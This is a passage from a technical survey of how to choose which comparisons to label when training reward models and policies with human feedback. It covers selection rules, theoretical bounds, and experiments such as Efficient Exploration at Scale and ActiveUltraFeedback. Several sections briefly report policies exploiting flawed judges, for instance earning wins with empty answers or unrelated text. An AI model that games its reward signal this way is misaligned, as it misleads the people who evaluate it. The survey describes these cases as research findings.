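Optimal experimental design is an older branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take. Its most common criterion, D-optimality, selects the pairs that maximize the determinant of $V$, which shrinks the volume of parameter values consistent with the labels. One more label multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)\,u(z)^2$. In the example above, labeling a near-tie that differs in length would raise the determinant by 1%, and labeling one that differs in politeness would raise it by 25%.

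All these rules are designed to make the reward model accurate across the whole pool of candidate pairs. If the uncertainty is the same, they give a pair of terrible outputs the same priority for labeling as a pair of excellent ones.

Rules from research on dueling bandits aim at finding good outputs. A dueling bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. One solution is to judge each option by an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of its quality. With $\hat r$ for the estimated score, $y'$ for a comparison output and $c$ for a constant that sets the degree of optimism, the rule selects

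$$y = \underset{y}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \big[\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y') + c\, u(z_{y,y'})\big]$$

Suppose $c = 1$. An output with an estimated advantage of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.8 scores 1.5, so the rule selects it over one with an advantage of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, which scores 1.2. An output with an estimated advantage of −2 and an uncertainty of 0.8 scores −1.2, so the rule does not select it even though it is as uncertain as the first.

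Thompson sampling strikes a similar balance through random draws. Liu, Chen and colleagues sample several outputs from the current policy, draw one reward model at random from the ensemble, and select the output it scores highest. An output that only some of the models score highly is therefore selected some of the time. If the judges are users of a live product, both outputs should be good, so the program draws another reward model and selects the output that one scores highest. Paid labelers can be shown worse outputs, so for them the program selects the second output for which the models' predictions vary most.

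They compared these two versions with a rule that picks the most uncertain pair, using a simulated labeler and summaries of Reddit posts. The version for live users produced the best outputs during collection but improved the policy least efficiently. The version for paid labelers improved it most efficiently, ahead of the rule based only on uncertainty. Labels therefore helped the policy most when one output was plausibly the best available and the comparison was also uncertain. Cercola and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixing the two aims when they optimized a standard mathematical test function. Their rule needed the fewest comparisons when it gave equal weight to strong rivals and uncertain ones.

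A selection rule can only choose from the candidates it is given. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that several earlier methods drew candidates from a fixed model or data set. Even a rule designed to pick the best output would then miss any output that only the optimized policy produces.

### What the theory guarantees

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that picking prompts at random can leave a large error. In its constructed case, each of $N$ prompts has two possible answers, and all but one of the prompts have the same feature difference. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that random selection never reaches the odd prompt and that every label favors the better answer. The reward model then fits the other prompts perfectly but prefers the wrong answer for the odd prompt. Selecting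 the comparison with the largest $u(z)$ would reach the odd prompt within the first two labels.

However, the theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. The policy loses about 9.2 points of reward on the odd prompt, but less than 0.001 points on average across all prompts. Random selection is therefore a good choice if all prompts matter equally, but a poor one if that one prompt is dangerous. The proof also assumes there are far fewer labels than prompts.

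Das and colleagues' own method, Active Preference Optimization, selects both the prompt and the pair of answers with the largest $u(z)$. They proved that its worst-case loss falls roughly as

$$d\,\sqrt{\kappa / T}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $T$ is the number of labels and $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. Halving the loss takes four times as many labels. The version published in 2025 adds that, in some problems, no method can do better than $d/\sqrt{T}$. The factor $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest gap in scores. It is 4 if all pairs are ties, about 150 if gaps reach 5, and about 22,000 if they reach 10.

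*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents an algorithm that limits the total number of labels a developer needs. It processes prompts one at a time and requests a label only when $u(z)$ exceeds a threshold. It requests at most roughly $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels, however many prompts arrive, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in quality, across all prompts, between the best answer and any worse one. The algorithm must be given $\Delta$ in advance, and the guarantee assumes $\Delta$ is above zero. For language models, $\Delta$ could be tiny, since changing one word may make an answer only slightly worse. Reducing $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the limit by 100.

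These results describe how the number of labels needed grows, but they are little help in deciding how many to collect. With 4,096 features, $d^2$ alone is about 17 million.

The exponential growth in $\kappa$ reflects a real problem with lopsided comparisons. Suppose two good answers have true scores of 6 and 8, and a developer compares each with a poor answer that scores 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the answer scoring 6 loses about once in 400 comparisons and the answer scoring 8 about once in 3,000, so it would take thousands of labels to tell them apart. If the developer compares the two good answers directly, the better one wins 88% of the time.

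*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by improving the rival in stages. During each stage, one output of every pair comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed rival. Training favors policies that could plausibly beat the rival often, given the labels so far. At the end of the stage, the new policy becomes the rival, and training starts again from the original model. There are about $R$ stages, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. Chen and colleagues proved that the number of labels needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows as $dR^7/\epsilon^2$. In every earlier guarantee, that number grew exponentially with $R$.

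The result answers an open theoretical question, but the seventh power is steep. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ exceeds $e^R$ for every range $R$ from 2 to 21, and a gap of 21 corresponds to odds of more than a billion to one. The guarantee also assumes that the probability of each preference is a linear function of known features and that the KL penalty is very weak. The more practical lesson is that the reward model learns little from pairing new outputs with old ones once the new outputs almost always win.

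*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) criticizes rules that choose pairs only by the width of the uncertainty. Suppose a reward model estimates one pair's score gap at 3, give or take 2, and another's at 0.2, give or take 0.8. D-optimality and the related G-optimality, which reduces the largest uncertainty in the pool, favor the first pair. But that pair's gap is almost certainly positive, so there is little doubt about which output is better. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the width of the uncertainty, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so it selects the second.

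They illustrate the saving with $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a true gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap of $\epsilon$. A rule based only on width spreads its labels evenly and needs roughly $d/\epsilon^2$ of them to rank every pair correctly. The new rule needs roughly $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, the old rule needs 10,000 labels and the new one 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

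Zhao and Jun proved a bound for a more elaborate algorithm. The bound is instance-dependent, meaning it is lower when the particular set of pairs is easier to rank. Its main term is within a constant factor of the minimum that any method needs. That factor is about 3 if no true gap exceeds 3, and about 19 if gaps reach 5. The proof requires the algorithm to finish by collecting new labels on every pair it selected in its main phase, which roughly doubles the number of labels. The algorithm also assumes there are no exact ties, since it would never finish ranking a tied pair.

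Correctly ranking every pair is a questionable goal for training a policy. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to the pair with a gap of 0.1, where choosing the wrong output matters least. Zhao and Jun leave open how their reward model's accuracy affects the policy. Lindner and colleagues' rule, which targets differences between candidate policies, would rarely select such a pair.

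### How uncertainty estimates fail

Members of an ensemble can share an error. They learn from the same labels and often use the same pretrained network, so they may all overvalue length, for example. Disagreement and information gain are then close to zero for padded answers, so neither rule will select those answers for labeling. Shared errors are especially likely when the members are heads on a frozen language model. If the model's internal representation doesn't distinguish real citations from invented ones, no head can learn the difference, and all of them will agree.

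The practical version of Ji and colleagues' method relies even more on confident predictions. It replaces $u(z)$ with the gap between a single model's predicted scores and requests a label only when that gap is small. At their main threshold of 1.5, people judge the pairs on which the model is less than 82% sure. On the rest, the program trains the policy on the model's own prediction as if it were a label, so it reinforces confident mistakes instead of sending them to a person. With only one model, the method also can't tell pair A from pair B. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this version.

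Noise can make a worthless pair look informative. Suppose both outputs of pair B are gibberish and people choose between them at random. The ensemble's predictions imply that a label would provide 0.53 bits of information, but it actually provides none. One label shifts weight toward the members that predicted 0.9 and the next may shift it back, so the rule can keep selecting similar pairs. Odd outputs are likely to cause this problem because few labeled outputs resemble them. This may help explain why choosing by disagreement made some policies worse in the 2017 experiments on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences.

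Differences between labelers cause a similar problem. Zhou and Biyik designed PreferenceEKF for the preferences of a single labeler. When they used labels from a crowd, none of the five methods they tested predicted the choices well. If half of the labelers like short answers and half like long ones, more labels will not resolve the disagreement, but a model that assumes one shared scale may treat it as a lack of data.

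Labeling pairs in batches can waste labels in another way. The practical version of Active Preference Optimization ranks the whole pool once, sends the top pairs to labelers, and updates its uncertainty only after the batch. If the top pairs all resemble one another, most of the labels are redundant. Suppose the earlier example has a third feature, humor, and nobody has labeled pairs that differ in politeness or humor. If the politeness pairs rank slightly higher, a batch of 96 near-ties may consist only of them. The uncertainty about politeness then falls from 1 to 0.2, but the uncertainty about humor stays at 1. Splitting the batch evenly between the two would reduce both to 0.28.

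With fixed features, the program can keep a batch varied by adding each selected pair to $V$ before choosing the next one, because the calculation needs the pair's features and predicted probability but not its label. But an ensemble's disagreement doesn't change until its members train on the new labels, so a developer has to enforce variety another way, such as by limiting the number of similar prompts in a batch.

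The estimates are also least reliable on the outputs an optimized policy will produce, where they matter most. The Laplace approximation describes the loss only near the trained parameters, and PreferenceEKF covers only the parameter directions that mattered during its initial training. Both can miss other reward models that fit the existing labels but score unfamiliar outputs very differently. The usual checks don't reveal this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), for example, ranks test examples by estimated uncertainty and measures the reward model's error on the least uncertain half. This tests the estimate only on outputs like those in the data set, which may not include the high-reward outputs the policy will produce.

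The Bradley-Terry formula can hide uncertainty there too. Suppose a new policy's output is compared with one from the starting model, and half of the ensemble puts the score gap at 5 while the other half puts it at 9. The members disagree widely about how good the new output is, but their predicted probabilities are 99.3% and 99.99%. The variance of those probabilities is only about 0.00001, while the variance of the score gap is 4. Liu, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the score gap in their rule for picking the most uncertain pair. Comparing two of the new policy's outputs also helps, since their scores are usually closer.

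Neither remedy works when all the ensemble members make the same mistake. A developer can guard against that by choosing part of each batch at random from the current policy's outputs. If 5% of those outputs have a flaw that the whole ensemble rewards, labelers comparing 100 random pairs will see about ten outputs with that flaw.

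## How many labels uncertainty-based selection saves

Estimates of the share of labels that uncertainty-based selection saves range from zero to more than 90%. The largest estimate also includes the benefit of online training, in which the labeler judges the current policy's outputs. The experiments differ in their selection rules, their baselines and whether they train a reward model on the labels. Almost all used simulated labelers.

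### A tenfold saving with online training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports the largest saving. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They simulated the labeler with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. For each comparison, the simulated labeler picked the preferred response at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

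The researchers compared four procedures.

| Procedure | Policy that writes the answers | Pair sent to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random answers |
| Periodic | The latest policy, retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random answers |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Online with chosen pairs | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Of the 120 possible pairs of 16 answers, the one whose predicted preference varies most across 100 reward model heads |

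Online training with selected pairs needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. The researchers saved the offline policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on test prompts, so overoptimization doesn't explain the gap.

The tenfold saving came partly from training online and partly from choosing which pairs to label. Online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training, so choosing the pairs saved less than tenfold on its own. The benefit of online training didn't come only from fresher labels, because the online procedures updated the policy partly on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline procedure used two random ones.

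Online training also had to avoid the collapse that earlier online algorithms had suffered. Each update changes an answer's log-probability in proportion to a signal, $p - 1/2$, where $p$ is the reward model's probability that the answer beats its rival. If $p = 0.6$, the answer's signal is +0.1 and its rival's is −0.1. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. A nudge of 0.02, for example, would change them to +0.12 and −0.08, so training would raise the better answer's log-probability more strongly than it lowers the worse one's. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also prevented the collapse, but gave worse results.

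The paper projects that the saving would reach 1,000-fold at a million labels, where online training with chosen pairs would match offline training on a billion. This extends the offline results 5,000-fold beyond the 200,000 labels the researchers used. They fitted each procedure's win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ online labels grows as a power of $n$. The tenfold and 1,000-fold figures imply a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%, which no run has tested.

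The paper's examples suggest that choosing pairs can save labels by avoiding near-duplicate answers. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection uses some labels on pairs like the first, which even a crude measure of uncertainty can avoid. But this can't explain a large saving unless near-duplicates are very common. If 30% of random pairs were uninformative, avoiding them all would save only 30% of the labels.

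### No consistent gain over random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in online DPO on four policies with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters. Online DPO uses comparisons of the policy's own fresh answers. The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable (highest entropy), then the answer pairs from those prompts with the largest gap in DPO's implicit score, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

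Automatic judges, ranging from a small DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5, labeled the pairs and compared each trained policy with its starting version. The training settings imply about 10,000 labels per run.

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random pairs did better in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In three of these, the policy trained on selected pairs won only 49% to 52% of comparisons with its starting version, so the labels had hardly improved it.

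The researchers suggest that selection may instead protect fragile policies from losing general abilities. The table shows the seven combinations in which average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 9 points under at least one method.

| Task | Judge | Policy | Change with random pairs | Change with selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver-7B | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | +0.1 |
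| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Instruction following | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Instruction following | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instruction following | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| Instruction following | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Selection kept Gemma-2B from losing accuracy on the harmlessness task but not on instruction following, and one policy lost accuracy only with selected pairs. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation was 14 to 19 points wherever accuracy fell this far. One run losing about 30 points while the other two lost little would produce that much spread, so a few unlucky runs could explain the whole pattern.

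The collapses also show flaws in the judges. In one case, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero, yet Beaver-7B preferred the trained policy to the starting version more than 70% of the time. Human labelers would probably not keep choosing empty answers, so protection against this failure may matter less when people provide the labels.

Selection was also slow. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. Oh and colleagues consider this 20-fold increase hard to justify. But if each cycle covered 64 pairs, as the training settings suggest, selection added about 2.7 seconds per label, or 7.5 hours for 10,000 labels. The stronger objection is that the rule didn't save any human labels, since the added time would be acceptable if it had.

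### Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that two rules for picking one good answer and one bad one reduced the number of labels needed. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected answers from 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A reward model with 20 heads estimated each answer's score and the uncertainty of that score. A judge based on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then provided the labels.

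The first rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality:

$$(y, y') = \underset{y \neq y'}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \big[(\hat r(y) + c\,\sigma(y)) - (\hat r(y') - c\,\sigma(y'))\big]$$

Here, $\hat r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores across the heads, and $c$ is a constant. The second rule, Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS), draws a random score for every answer from that answer's plausible range and picks the answer with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest.

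Suppose a prompt has four answers.

| Answer | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.9 to 0.9 |

DeltaUCB picks B and D, because B could score as high as 3.5 and D as low as −1.9. DRTS pairs A or B with C or D. Standard bandit rules, which are designed to find the best answer, compare A with B. A rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain preference chooses C and D, two bad answers.

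The next table compares policies and reward models trained on the pairs each rule selected. The second and third columns give the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected answers, on a scale of 1 to 5. The remaining columns give percentage-point gains over the starting model, on four benchmarks for policies and on RewardBench 2 for reward models. SimPO is an alternative to DPO that adjusts scores for length.

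| Selection rule | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Policy, DPO | Policy, SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +4.6 | +16.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 3.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling, a bandit rule | 4.9 | 4.6 | +2.3 | +10.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +12.7 | +18.1 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +12.0 | +17.5 | +33.9 |
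| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B, no labels | 4.5 | 2.9 | +13.7 | +14.5 | +10.0 |

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs, using at least 83% fewer labels. Reward models needed 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full random set, a saving of about a third.

The saving for policies depends heavily on training with DPO. With SimPO, training on all 60,000 random pairs gave a gain of 16.6 points, more than any rule achieved with DPO. DRTS gained only 1.5 points more, about as much as results vary between training runs, but it reached its best performance with far fewer pairs. A developer who already has many random comparisons might therefore gain more by changing the training algorithm than by choosing new pairs.

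In the last row, always preferring the larger Qwen model's answer, as Geng and colleagues had proposed, produced the best DPO policy without any labels. When one answer is clearly better, the label is mostly predictable, so large quality gaps may reduce the number of training pairs a policy needs without making each human judgment more valuable. The same labeling rule worked poorly for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in answers from only two models.

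The label count also leaves out prior training and tuning. The researchers built the reward model used for selection on Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already learned from a large collection of human and AI judgments. They also tried 12 combinations of settings for each uncertainty-based rule and chose among them by benchmark results. A developer who paid people for labels could rarely afford to collect several data sets and keep the best. Across five random seeds, the average DPO gain was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, somewhat below the figures in the table but still well above random selection.

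### Choosing pairs by their effect on the policy

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs by how they would change the policy's parameters. It uses the uncertainty measure $u(z)$ from the theory of reward models with fixed features, but $z$ is now the difference between the gradients of two answers' implicit scores. The gradient shows which parameters to change, and by how much, to raise an answer's score. A pair ranks highly if training on it would change the policy in a direction that earlier labels have not covered.

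A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the researchers computed gradients only for a small set of added weights and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the selection rule would otherwise favor short answers. After each selection, the program recalculated the uncertainty of the remaining pairs to keep the batch varied.

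In every round, the researchers sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the latest policy and chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. They trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. Public reward models trained on human comparisons labeled the pairs and scored the results. The gradient rule generally earned higher average scores than random selection and two other rules. On summaries with Llama-2, its lead had disappeared by the last round. The researchers expect selection rules to perform more alike as models get larger or labels get noisier.

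The DeBERTa reward model that scored the question-answering policies was also the weakest judge Oh and colleagues used. In their experiments, policies trained against it could win nearly all comparisons while answering questions with unrelated text. Lin and colleagues used far fewer labels, which made such failures less likely, but a higher score from this model is still weak evidence of a better policy.

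A separate test supports choosing data for a particular policy. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of examples, then trained each version separately on three sets of comparisons. The comparison set that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. For a simplified class of policies and enough labels, they proved that the gap between a DPO policy and the best policy is, up to constants,

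$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction of change in the parameters affects what the best policy produces, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction. The symbol $\dagger$ denotes a generalized inverse. The formula gives little weight to errors that hardly affect the policy.

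Suppose two separate directions have importance 9 and 1, and each label informs only one of them. Splitting the labels equally gives a trace of 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Putting three quarters of them into the more important direction gives 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, so the same quality needs 20% fewer labels. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method calculates both matrices from the starting policy. The guarantee weakens as the distance between the two policies grows, so the method is less reliable for a heavily optimized policy.

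Han and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2-large and 175 comparisons, then with Pythia-2.8B and a data set of 160,800 human choices released by Anthropic. They trained policies on 50% or 60% of the human choices, selected either arbitrarily or by their method. GPT-4.1 judged the policies trained on the method's selections to be better at both percentages.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Policy | Labeler | Selection rule | Baseline | Labels | Result |
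|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Gemma, 9B | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Greatest variance across 100 heads | Offline training, random pairs | Under 20,000 against 200,000 | Equal win rate, partly due to online training |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models, 1.7B to 7B | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Unpredictable prompts, then largest implicit score gap | Online DPO, random pairs | About 10,000 each | Random better in 17 of 27 cases |
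| Melikidze and colleagues | Tülu 3, 8B | Qwen3, 235B | DRTS or DeltaUCB | Random pairs from the same 30 models | 5,000 to 10,000 against 60,000 | Chosen pairs better with DPO |
| Lin and colleagues | Three models, 2B to 7B | Reward models fitted to human choices | Largest gradient-based uncertainty | Online DPO, random pairs | 50 per round each | Chosen pairs generally better |
| Han and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8B | Recorded human choices | Most information about the policy | Arbitrary pairs from the same data | 80,400 or 96,480 each | Chosen pairs better |

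Much of the conflict comes from calling different rules by the same name. Oh and colleagues describe their rule as uncertainty-based, but its second step picks the pairs that the policy ranks most confidently, which are those with the largest gap between the two answers' implicit scores. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit score is zero and the gaps contain no information. Later, a large gap often means that the policy already ranks the pair correctly. Lin and colleagues tested a closely related rule on Llama-2. It did well in early rounds, when many confident rankings were wrong, but ended up worse than random selection. Their own rule avoids the problem at the start of training because it uses gradients, which differ between answers even when all the scores are zero.

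DRTS and DeltaUCB also favor large gaps, yet they worked well. They estimated the gaps with a reward model that already contained a lot of information about quality, and they chose among answers from both very weak and very strong models. The implicit score in online DPO starts without that information, and a single policy's answers usually differ less.

It also matters whether the labels are used to train a reward model. DPO trains the policy on the labeled answers themselves, so a pair of mediocre answers gives it little worth imitating, however informative the comparison. A reward model can learn from the same pair and then score answers better than either one. This fits the results of Melikidze and colleagues, who found that picking the most uncertain preference did worse than random selection for DPO but about as well as random selection for reward models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*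 used a similar rule with a reward model and found a clear gain, which also fits. In that paper, online training without a reward model did only somewhat better than offline training.

The measured saving depends on how strong the baseline is. If Oh and colleagues had compared their selected pairs with an offline policy, the gain from online training might have made the selection rule look useful. Likewise, the tenfold saving would be smaller if it were measured against online training with random pairs.

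Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that a policy's fresh answers are already so informative that random pairs are hard to improve on. This can't be the whole reason, because selection from fresh answers helped in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and in most of Lin and colleagues' tests. But the range of answers does matter. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to answers from the 15 largest models, its gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With answers from the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. A strong policy's own samples may resemble the narrower pool, although Melikidze and colleagues didn't test random selection from it.

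The labeling budget also limits how much a selection rule can help. Lin and colleagues chose one pair in 60, which left a lot of room for a good rule to improve on a random choice. Han and colleagues chose half or more of their pool, so a random choice would already include, on average, at least half of the pairs their method selected. But a small budget doesn't guarantee a saving, since a reward model trained on few labels may estimate its uncertainty badly.

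The results are best explained by differences in the selection rules and in whether a reward model was used. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly by running the same rules on the same fresh answers, once with a reward model and once with DPO. Oh and colleagues' result is good evidence against their own rule, but not against selecting pairs on which a reward model's heads disagree.

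### What remains untested with human labelers

Only Han and colleagues used human labels, and those were collected long before the selection. In the other experiments, models supplied every label. *AERO* (2026), a newer method that selects comparisons by ensemble disagreement, also uses a reward model both to label its queries and to evaluate the trained policy.

In both *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the labeler also judged the results, so a policy that exploited the labeler's mistakes would appear to improve. Melikidze and colleagues reduced this problem with separate benchmarks, including math problems with known answers, on which DRTS gained 5.5 points and random selection gained 2.4. Still, their labeler agreed with human annotators only 62.7% of the time in a validation test.

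People may also make more mistakes on the pairs a rule selects. Suppose a label is correct 75% of the time on a random pair but only 60% of the time on a selected pair, because the answers are odd or hard to compare. The first label provides about 0.19 bits of information about which answer is better and the second about 0.03, so selected pairs would need more than six times as many labels to provide the same information per pair. That could cancel most of a tenfold saving. The labeler in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* makes more errors when two answers have similar scores, but its error rate doesn't otherwise rise when an answer is long, technical or strange.

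Speed is another obstacle. With 20,000 labels and an update after every 64, the policy and reward model change about 310 times, which would take about six years at the roughly weekly pace of Bai and colleagues' updates. A team could get closer to the simulated procedure by having many labelers work at once and updating the models continuously, but Ziegler and colleagues tried continuous collection and came to prefer batches. With larger and less frequent batches, the procedure would resemble periodic retraining, and the selection rule would rely on outdated uncertainty estimates.

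## Asking people to judge simulated behavior before a policy is trained

People can label a policy's outputs only after the policy has produced them. A language model's bad answer does little harm if only a paid labeler reads it, but a robot would have to fall off a ledge before anyone could label the fall. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed collecting the labels in simulation. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), creates simulated behavior, asks a person to judge it, and trains a reward model on the judgments before any agent acts on that model. Unlike most selection rules, ReQueST is also not limited to choosing among outputs that already exist.

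### How ReQueST works

The program first learns a simulator from recorded behavior. Reddy and colleagues recorded random actions, but safe demonstrations by experts could serve instead. With $s_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, the simulator estimates how probable a trajectory $\tau$ is:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

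The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and each later factor is the probability that an action leads to the next state. If the states are images, the program compresses each one into a short list of numbers, which makes the later search easier.

Next, the program constructs a trajectory for a person to label. It repeatedly adjusts the states and actions to raise a score $J(\tau)$, much as training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss. The person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four classifiers learns to predict these labels. Each label has a fixed reward, which in one task was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the ensemble assigned a step a 90% probability of being neutral and a 10% probability of being unsafe, the step's predicted reward was −1.

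The program then refits the ensemble, constructs new trajectories with it, and repeats the cycle until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. An agent acts in the real environment only after this process ends. It uses the simulator to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, chooses the sequence with the highest predicted reward, takes the first action in that sequence, and plans again. This technique is called model predictive control.

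### The four selection rules

In each round, the program builds one trajectory for each of four selection rules. The last column describes the clips these rules produced in Car Racing, a simple video game viewed from above.

| What the trajectory maximizes | Error it can expose | Clip in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Cases that the existing labels don't settle, such as the exact edge of a dangerous area | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
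| Predicted reward | Useless or harmful behavior that the reward model scores highly | The car drives along the road and takes a turn |
| Negative predicted reward | Dangers missing from the labels, or harmless behavior that the reward model considers dangerous | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Novelty | Mistakes about unfamiliar states on which the whole ensemble agrees | The car stays still |

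The uncertainty score, $J_u$, is the ensemble's expected information gain, the same quantity that some rules use to choose comparisons, averaged over the trajectory's steps. With $\hat r$ for the predicted reward, the two reward scores are

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_t \hat r_t, \qquad J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$$

The novelty score, $J_n$, is the average of $-e^{-\text{distance}}$ over all pairs of a state in the new trajectory and a labeled state. It is close to −1 when the new states are almost identical to the labeled ones and close to 0 when they are far from all of them.

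Maximizing predicted reward in the simulator catches errors early because the agent will later search for the same thing. If the reward model overvalues a useless behavior enough that an agent would prefer it, the simulator search is likely to find that behavior before the agent does, and a person can correct the score. This rule doesn't depend on disagreement within the ensemble, so it can find errors that all the members share. It can't find good behavior that the reward model scores too low.

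In a navigation task used by Reddy and colleagues, an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. The initial demonstrations ran from the lower left corner up and to the right, ending at the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these and also predicted high reward past the goal in the same direction. The first trajectories that maximized predicted reward therefore ended in the upper right corner. After the simulated user labeled them neutral and answered a few more queries, new trajectories that maximized predicted reward began to cluster inside the goal.

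### Informative or believable clips

A search for extreme scores can produce footage that no one could interpret. ReQueST therefore maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ sets how much the program favors trajectories that the simulator considers probable. Suppose trajectory A has a selection score of 5 and a log-probability of −10, while B has a score of 3 and a log-probability of −2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 4 for A and 2.8 for B, so the person sees the more informative A. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 0 and 2, so the person sees the more believable B.

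At $\lambda = 0$, the program can put the agent in places that no action would take it to. At $\lambda = \infty$, the program chooses only the start and the actions, and the simulator determines everything that follows.

The best value of $\lambda$ differed among the three tasks. An intermediate value worked best for recognizing handwritten digits, where the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4. In navigation, the researchers compared only the two extremes and had designed the task so that $\lambda = 0$ would succeed and $\lambda = \infty$ would fail. In Car Racing, $\lambda = \infty$ worked best. Finite values, even high ones, produced incomprehensible clips unless the researchers started each clip from a real recorded frame and restricted the search in other ways.

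Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training environment resembled the test environment. Strange clips are worth labeling when the agent will face unfamiliar states, but a developer setting $\lambda$ may not know how unfamiliar those states will be.

### Results with simulated users

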